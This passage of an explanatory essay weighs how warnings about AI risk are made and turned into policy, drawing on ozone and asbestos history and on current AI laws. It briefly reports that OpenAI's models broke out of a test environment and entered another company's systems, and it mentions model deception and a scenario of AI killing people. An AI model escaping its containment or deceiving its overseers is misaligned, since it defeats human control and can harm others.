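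Second, he argues that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These facts make it hard to believe that marketing departments invented the warnings. Alexander does overstate one fact when he says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton had spent ten years at Google. It would also be strange marketing for Hubinger to write, in a post with 40 million views, that his employer did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

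But Ball's criticism holds even if the executives are sincere. He suspects that they have come to believe the myth themselves, and his main objection is to how they frame the subject. Clarence Cook Little sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco companies used him because his view suited them. An AI company could likewise benefit from its leaders' real fears, for example if governments concluded that only a few large firms should build advanced AI. Kokotajlo, a critic of the companies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates were not trying to help the companies, but that many were in danger of becoming "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

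Critics closer to the industry make the opposite accusation. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors for turning consumers against AI. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI say that safety rules would favour Anthropic, which took early investment from some of the same donors. Both sides can name people who profit from the other's opinion, so we cannot judge how dangerous AI is from their motives.

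### What surveys of researchers can show

Alexander's survey continues a series that Grace and her colleagues have run since 2016. The 2023 round had 2,778 participating researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, but most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast a great deal. In the first survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. The organisers asked other respondents about nearly the same event, when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the answer was 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that respondents were giving numbers they had no way to estimate.

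Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, accepts that such surveys document serious concern but points out that they do not measure a rate of extinction. He also objects to people repeating a warning until it becomes a deadline. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which states a possibility. A forecast would require separate arguments that dangerous systems will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, and that every safeguard will fail.

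Pinker's essay shows how easily people confuse the dates in a warning. He begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, and remarks that 2027, which the authors had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. If nothing terrible happens in 2027, many people will probably call the scenario a false alarm anyway.

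The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species. Surveys also help to explain why this need not contradict warnings about extinction, since someone can agree with it and still put the long-run chance of extinction at 10 per cent.

### The public's view

Critics such as those Alexander answers often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments that tested this claim with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Those who saw the headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe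 but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the claim about individuals, who can worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on fraud or discrimination.

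In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Yet earlier that year the Seismic Foundation, a group that promotes AI safety, had found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

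These results are compatible, because a person who says she is concerned when a pollster asks about extinction may still put her job first. They do not show how much Coxon changed public opinion, because the pollsters asked different questions at different times. To measure his effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after 8 September.

Wennerberg suspects that the way people warn about AI makes them less convincing. He believes they are sincere, but finds it bizarre that they can mention a real chance of human extinction like a fun fact, or bury it in careful qualifications, when most people who believed it would be beside themselves. He finds the activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe, even if they seem a little mad. But experiments suggest that such protests are a poor solution, because people trusted a scientist's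 findings less after she had been arrested at a protest. Showing alarm may therefore make people who warn about AI seem more sincere but less reliable.

### Staying or leaving

An employee who thinks her company is building something dangerous also has to decide whether to give her warning from inside the company or after leaving it. On 8 October, a month after Coxon resigned, Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

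There is a strong case for worried researchers to leave an AI company. A researcher who stays helps the company advance, and her presence reassures the public that careful people are in charge. She may also depend on the company for her income and most of her friends, which makes it harder for her to judge the company fairly. If she leaves, she can speak more freely, and giving up shares shows that she means what she says. Amodei's career suggests that a worried minority can achieve little from within. According to Alexander, he led the faction at OpenAI that put safety first, and it usually lost to the one that put business first.

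But Amodei then helped found Anthropic, which Coxon believes is now trapped in the same race, convinced that nobody else will act responsibly. Leaving does not reduce the danger if the people who leave start a competitor, or if their old employer replaces them with people who are less worried. The economist Albert Hirschman described a version of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so fewer people remain who will complain.

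Insiders can also see evidence that outsiders cannot, and some can act on it. OpenAI's own testers found the problems that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks after Coxon's resignation. If the testers had all resigned the year before, the company might have released the model.

Whether to resign therefore depends on the employee's job. Someone who runs safety tests that managers heed may prevent more harm by staying, while someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable, gives up little influence over safety by leaving. The choice is hardest for safety researchers whose managers ignore their warnings. They can decide in advance what would make them resign, such as a test result or a broken promise, so that they do not keep finding reasons to stay. Confidentiality agreements make both staying and leaving less useful, because they can stop an employee from describing the evidence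 in either case.

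## What turns a warning into policy

Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments signed a treaty to limit them. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but the European Union did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Both warnings were true, so how quickly governments act must depend on more than whether a warning is true.

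### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals with low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and losing 1 per cent of it would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year, according to a 1971 estimate.

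Molina and Rowland also called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray. Manufacturers replied with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested the two men were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told senators the theory was "purely speculative".

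The manufacturers soon lost the argument over spray cans. American shoppers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. In 1975 the company behind Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, and other large firms followed. Federal agencies banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and a few other countries passed their own bans, all before anyone had detected the damage that Molina and Rowland predicted.

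Then progress stalled. Most European governments refused to follow, and the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in the 1970s if they had known then what they knew now.

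Antarctic research stations recorded ozone levels about 20 per cent below normal in 1981, but their scientists did not publish the results that year. Japanese researchers reported the loss in 1984 without realising how important it was. In May 1985 a British team announced that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, and NASA's pictures soon made the "ozone hole" famous. Scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one.

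On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the 20th century. Governments later strengthened it, and by 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century. However, emissions from chemical manufacturing and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

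Thirteen years was fast for a treaty, but the technology allowed faster action. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) calculated that in 1975 manufacturers could have replaced nearly all the CFCs in sprays, which accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales, using methods that already existed or soon would. But they do not call the delay unreasonable, because in the 1970s the science was still uncertain and nobody had a credible estimate of what a full phase-out would cost.

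### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, wrote in 1898 of the "evil effects" of asbestos dust. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that Murray told a government inquiry about this patient in 1906 but added that factories were now trying to control the dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

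By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government waited until 1928 to order a proper study, which found scarred lungs in 66 per cent of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, but officials brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, a finding the factory's directors had tried to stop him publishing.

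In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year. They found that 45 of 47 patients had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste heaps as children. But Britain's new asbestos limits of 1969 did not take cancer into account. They were based on a single study by an asbestos company, and one of the men who carried it out later admitted that it was "not adequate for the purpose", according to The Independent.

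The industry benefited because the diseases developed slowly. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. By the time a study proved harm, factories had usually reduced their dust, so managers could say that the danger had passed. Workers also took the healthy pensioners at the annual party as a sign that the work was safe, forgetting the colleagues who had died.

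The historian Peter Bartrip thinks this account relies too much on hindsight. In *Too little, too late?* (1998), he notes that the factory inspectors' report for 1899 gave asbestos fewer than six lines in 536 pages. The industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in Britain in 1921, and leading textbooks on occupational disease did not mention asbestos. He finds no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s, and the government regulated within about three years of that evidence appearing.

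Bartrip's argument is a good defence of the officials of 1906, but not of their successors. Even if we count from the British study of 1930 instead of Deane's report, the EU took 69 years to ban asbestos completely. If we count from the mesothelioma findings, it took 39 years, three times as long as the world took to act on ozone depletion.

The EU banned five of the six types of asbestos in 1991 but allowed many uses of the sixth, chrysotile, where it knew of no acceptable substitute, according to CORDIS, its research information service. In 1997 France became the ninth member state to ban asbestos, which gave supporters of an EU-wide ban a majority, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Asbestos Profile*. Countries had until 2005 to comply with the EU-wide ban. Gee and Greenberg estimate the eventual death toll in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000.

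### Five explanations for the difference

| Possible explanation | Ozone | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | None before the first bans; the ozone hole came before the treaty | Doctors and inspectors saw dying workers, but most of the public did not |
| Few producers | DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity | Large firms dominated and formed cartels |
| Substitutes | Cheap for sprays, expensive for refrigerators | Available for most uses by the 1970s |
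| Industry's position | Hostile at first; DuPont changed sides in 1986 | Hostile throughout |
| Who bore the harm | People everywhere | Mainly workers and their families |

Visible damage explains the timing of the ozone treaty better than it explains the earlier aerosol bans. Europe resisted controls until after the ozone hole was discovered, but Americans had already given up their sprays because of a theory. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, suggests that people could easily picture skin cancer and the loss of a protective shield, and that switching deodorants cost them little. Asbestos was already harming people, but few outside the factories and hospitals saw it. In 1982 a British television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47, and the government tightened its asbestos rules soon afterwards.

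CFCs had few producers, which made the ozone treaty easier to negotiate. The countries that signed it in 1987 made almost all CFCs. But concentration can also help an industry resist, as when asbestos companies used their cartels to slow the spread of substitutes.

Substitutes alone are a weak explanation for why governments act, because American oil refineries were already using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s. Asbestos stayed cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused. Regulation can also create substitutes. Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that early ozone policy contributed to the invention of replacements for CFCs, which then made stronger action easier. DuPont's behaviour fits this argument, since it dropped its research on replacements when the threat of regulation faded and supported controls when the threat returned.

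DuPont also stood to profit from regulation. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The ozone threat was real, though some sceptics claimed that chemical companies had invented it to sell new products. Asbestos firms, which owned mines as well as factories, had no comparable reason to change sides.

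Sunstein puts most weight on who would gain and who would pay. A country has reason to act alone when:

benefit to that country from its own cuts > cost to that country of making them

Ozone met this condition for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States cut CFCs alone, Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly from deaths avoided, at a cost of $21 billion. This result depended partly on giving future lives a lot of weight. According to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the actual cost was close to the agency's estimate. American officials thought the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, failed the same test because they expected high costs and small benefits. Responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit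 analysis is unreliable and that the two problems differ more than Sunstein allowed.

Asbestos complicates Sunstein's account, because a ban would have paid for itself many times over. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. But the savings would have gone to workers, hospitals and building owners, while manufacturers would have lost their business. In 1965 Turner Brothers, the leading British firm, made a profit of almost £9 million and was paying some widows £1 a week.

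We can't tell from two cases which of the five explanations is right, because most of them favoured action on ozone at once. But for decades asbestos had a few dominant producers and workable substitutes, and it still wasn't banned, so those advantages are evidently not enough. The bigger difference is that the people harmed by asbestos had little power over the people who profited from it, whereas with ozone, voters in rich countries feared skin cancer and the largest CFC producer came to want a treaty.

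### The twelve late lessons

Asbestos and ozone are two of the 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001. The twelve lessons its editors drew from the case studies fall into four groups.

| Aim | Lessons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what nobody knows | 1. Allow for ignorance as well as known risks. 2. Monitor health and the environment for the long term. 3. Look for blind spots. 4. Help different disciplines learn from each other. | British scientists did not begin checking whether cows passed "mad cow disease" to their calves until three years after they identified it. |
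| Judge the technology as people use it | 5. Study real conditions. 6. Question the claimed benefits. 7. Compare alternatives. | Asbestos rules covered parts of factories but ignored builders, who often breathed more dust. |
| Hear from more people | 8. Use local and lay knowledge. 9. Consider the values of different groups. 10. Keep regulators independent. | Officials ignored what factory inspectors reported about asbestos. |
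| Act in time | 11. Remove institutional obstacles. 12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern. | A British inquiry in 1917 found too little evidence to act on asbestos. |

The first lesson is to prepare even for dangers that nobody has imagined. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* suggests doing this by looking for features that would make any surprise worse. CFCs seemed harmless, but chemists knew that they were new to nature, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so any trouble they caused would take decades to go away.

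The editors also want governments to say how much proof they need before acting. Their scale runs from scientifically based suspicion, through reasonable grounds for concern and the balance of evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Laws can use these terms to set the alarm threshold.

The agency drew its lessons mostly from misses, and any rule that favours earlier action looks wise in such a collection. The American swine flu programme of 1976 also followed lesson 12, but it responded to a false alarm.

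*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) offers random sampling as an alternative. It criticises a different book, in which the political scientist David Vogel used selected cases to argue that Europe had overtaken the United States in precaution since 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues listed 2,878 risks from the literature and drew 100 at random, of which only five showed the reversal that Vogel described. Nobody has done a similar test of the twelve lessons, which would check whether governments that followed a lesson did better than those that did not across a random set of suspected dangers.

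Meynen, an environmental campaigner, objects that studying hazards one by one overlooks the economic system that lets companies pass their costs to other people. The asbestos figures support his point about costs, but his remedy, a new economic model, is much harder to test than any of the twelve lessons.

Case studies can show how a failure happened, though not how often a rule works. They are most useful for designing the link between a warning and a response, because the person who receives a warning is often free to do nothing.

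### Triggers agreed in advance

One remedy is to decide before an emergency how to respond to a particular warning sign. In 2020 the UN set aside money for floods in Bangladesh and agreed which river forecast would release it. The forecast came in July, and the World Food Programme sent more than 23,000 households about $53 each. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got no money.

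The World Health Organization (WHO) had a formal way to raise the alarm but no agreed response to follow it. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which in 2020 was the WHO's highest formal alarm. On 23 January 2020, the expert committee that advises him could not agree whether the new coronavirus qualified. He declared the emergency a week later, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China.

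The declaration let the WHO issue recommendations, but no country had to follow them. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The panel called February 2020 a "lost month", in which many governments waited to see what would happen. Many acted only after 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force.

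South Korea did much better in those weeks, and its preparation mattered more than the WHO's declaration. After an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, it had created a way to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, three days before the declaration, and approved the first test on 4 February.

Governments have since added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. It may attract more attention, but each country still decides how to respond, and the United States rejected the change.

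A trigger works best for a hazard that people can measure and have seen many times, such as a river flood. For a new danger, nobody knows which measurement to choose, and a badly chosen trigger can falsely reassure people while the danger appears somewhere else.

### A duty to answer

Where nobody can define a trigger, a law can at least require officials to reply to warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other accidents but can't make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must respond in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. This makes a warning less likely to get lost among several offices, as the evidence against Bernard Madoff did at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials can still refuse, which protects the public from false alarms.

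An official can still reply politely to a warning and change nothing. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, has studied why this happens with warnings of war. *Warning about War* (2019), which he wrote with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, disputes the common view that governments simply lack the will to act. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of the messenger, the message or the listener. It argues that officials are more likely to act if they already trust the source, and if the warning is specific and comes with a practical proposal.

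The best-known failed warning of mass killing met some of these conditions. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. He proposed to seize the weapons within 36 hours. His superiors forbade it, partly because 18 American soldiers had died in Somalia three months earlier and the UN feared another disaster. A better-written cable might not have overcome that fear. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people.

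Meyer and his colleagues caution against hindsight, as Wohlstetter did in writing about Pearl Harbor. They also rely on selected cases, so their advice is plausible but untested. It is easy to follow, however, because people who warn of a danger can control how specific they are, even if they have little influence over the politics of the government they are warning.

### Protected reporting

A government can't respond to a warning that someone has suppressed. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours, and he died of COVID-19 in February 2020.

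American aviation shows one way to protect people who report dangers. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The regulator pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes the names, so the people who can punish a pilot do not learn who wrote the report. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports, most of them about events too minor for accident investigators to notice.

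### Independent funding

An institution that issues warnings also needs funding that is hard to take away. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to computer security, including one in 1991 on ways to cut American greenhouse gas emissions.

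Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won both houses in 1994. They withdrew funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, about $22 million a year, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Critics had called the office slow and said other bodies could do its work. Some conservatives also resented its 1984 paper that doubted President Reagan's planned missile shield. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Instead, Congress has expanded a technology team at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

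The office's evenly split board did not protect it, because the people it advised could close it in any annual budget. Funding for several years at a time would have helped, but every source of money has drawbacks. The American drug regulator now gets much of its budget from fees that drug companies pay. This income is steadier than money that depends on an annual vote, but it gives critics reason to doubt the regulator's independence.

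### Staged measures that governments can undo

The first version of the Montreal Protocol was weak. It covered only CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and Molina and Rowland's theory implied that halving production would not be enough. But the treaty required governments to review the limits regularly, with advice from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. The panels published their findings without political censorship, and their members included experts from companies that had promised to give up the chemicals. Between 1990 and 2016, governments added new substances five times and sped up the timetable six times.

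A treaty built in stages requires less of governments at the start, when the evidence is weakest, and lets them relax or tighten the limits later. It also needs a way to stop companies from moving to countries that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members and, from 1990, paid developing countries for the extra cost of complying. But tightening its limits on CFCs took years, and a staged treaty may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

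### The warning about mirror life

Some scientists have tried to stop a danger before it exists. The molecules of living things have a "handedness", like a glove, and all natural proteins have the same one. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of these molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought nobody would be able to build one for at least ten years.

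Several of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a grant to study mirror cells and gave up the work. The group asked other researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not want to stop research on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, which may make useful drugs.

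Research bodies took up the warning quickly. In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and at the University of Manchester in September to discuss which research to restrict. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Some chemists objected that restrictions might spread to harmless work. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes in China, was among those who argued against stopping the field.

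These steps rely on scientists' cooperation, since neither a conference nor a UNESCO committee can stop a laboratory. But the case of mirror life has most of the advantages that the ozone case had in 1975. Few laboratories could make progress towards it, no industry depends on it, and researchers can pursue the useful molecules without building a living cell, so giving it up would mean losing very little. Scientists do not yet know whether the danger is real, and they may never find out if the moratorium holds.

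### What AI laws contain

The companies that build advanced AI would lose far more by stopping than Adamala did. So far, legislators have mostly asked them to disclose what they know.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, including their capability thresholds, and can be fined up to $1 million if they break it. This gives companies' own promises some legal force, though a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

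SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered another company's systems, nobody was hurt, so the law probably did not require a report.

The law also bars companies from punishing or silencing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Jacob Coxon worked on training models, so he might not have qualified. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. Large developers must let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and tell them each month what it has done in response, but the law places no such duty on the state.

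The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand information, test the model, require safeguards or order the developer to withdraw it, so it can respond in stages. But the Act does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert, just as the WHO's declaration did not oblige governments to act on COVID-19.

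Employees in the EU can use its general whistleblower law to report breaches of the Act. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what they have done about it. But the law covers breaches of rules, so someone who fears a danger that no rule mentions has less protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would fill part of that gap. It would protect people who report a substantial danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive the protection. It would not require any agency to investigate the reported danger. Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced models for government testing before release.

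| | Trigger for action | Duty to answer | Protected reporting | Independent funding | Staged response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reports only | Company must update its own staff | Safety staff | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Expert alert, but action is optional | Yes, to whistleblowers | For breaches of law | Public money for the AI Office | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | No | No | Broad | No | No |
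| Paris Call | No | No | No | No | No |

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Sharing alerts could help one company learn from another's accident. But the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

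Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such oversight could supply what the Paris Call lacks, but Guterres cannot require any government to negotiate.

AI shares some of the conditions that helped governments protect the ozone layer. A few companies build the most capable models, and they disagree about regulation, so some might support rules that suit them, as DuPont did. But CFCs were a small and barely profitable part of DuPont's business, and it could sell more expensive substitutes. Advanced models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no safer product is ready to replace them.

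A weak agreement can still be a useful start. In March 1985, two and a half years before the Montreal Protocol, governments signed a convention in Vienna that limited no chemicals and mentioned CFCs only in an annex. It committed them to share research and gave them a framework for negotiating a protocol, which they used after the ozone hole alarmed the public. The signers of the Paris Call could follow this example by setting a date to review the evidence and decide on limits, and by persuading the United States and China to take part.
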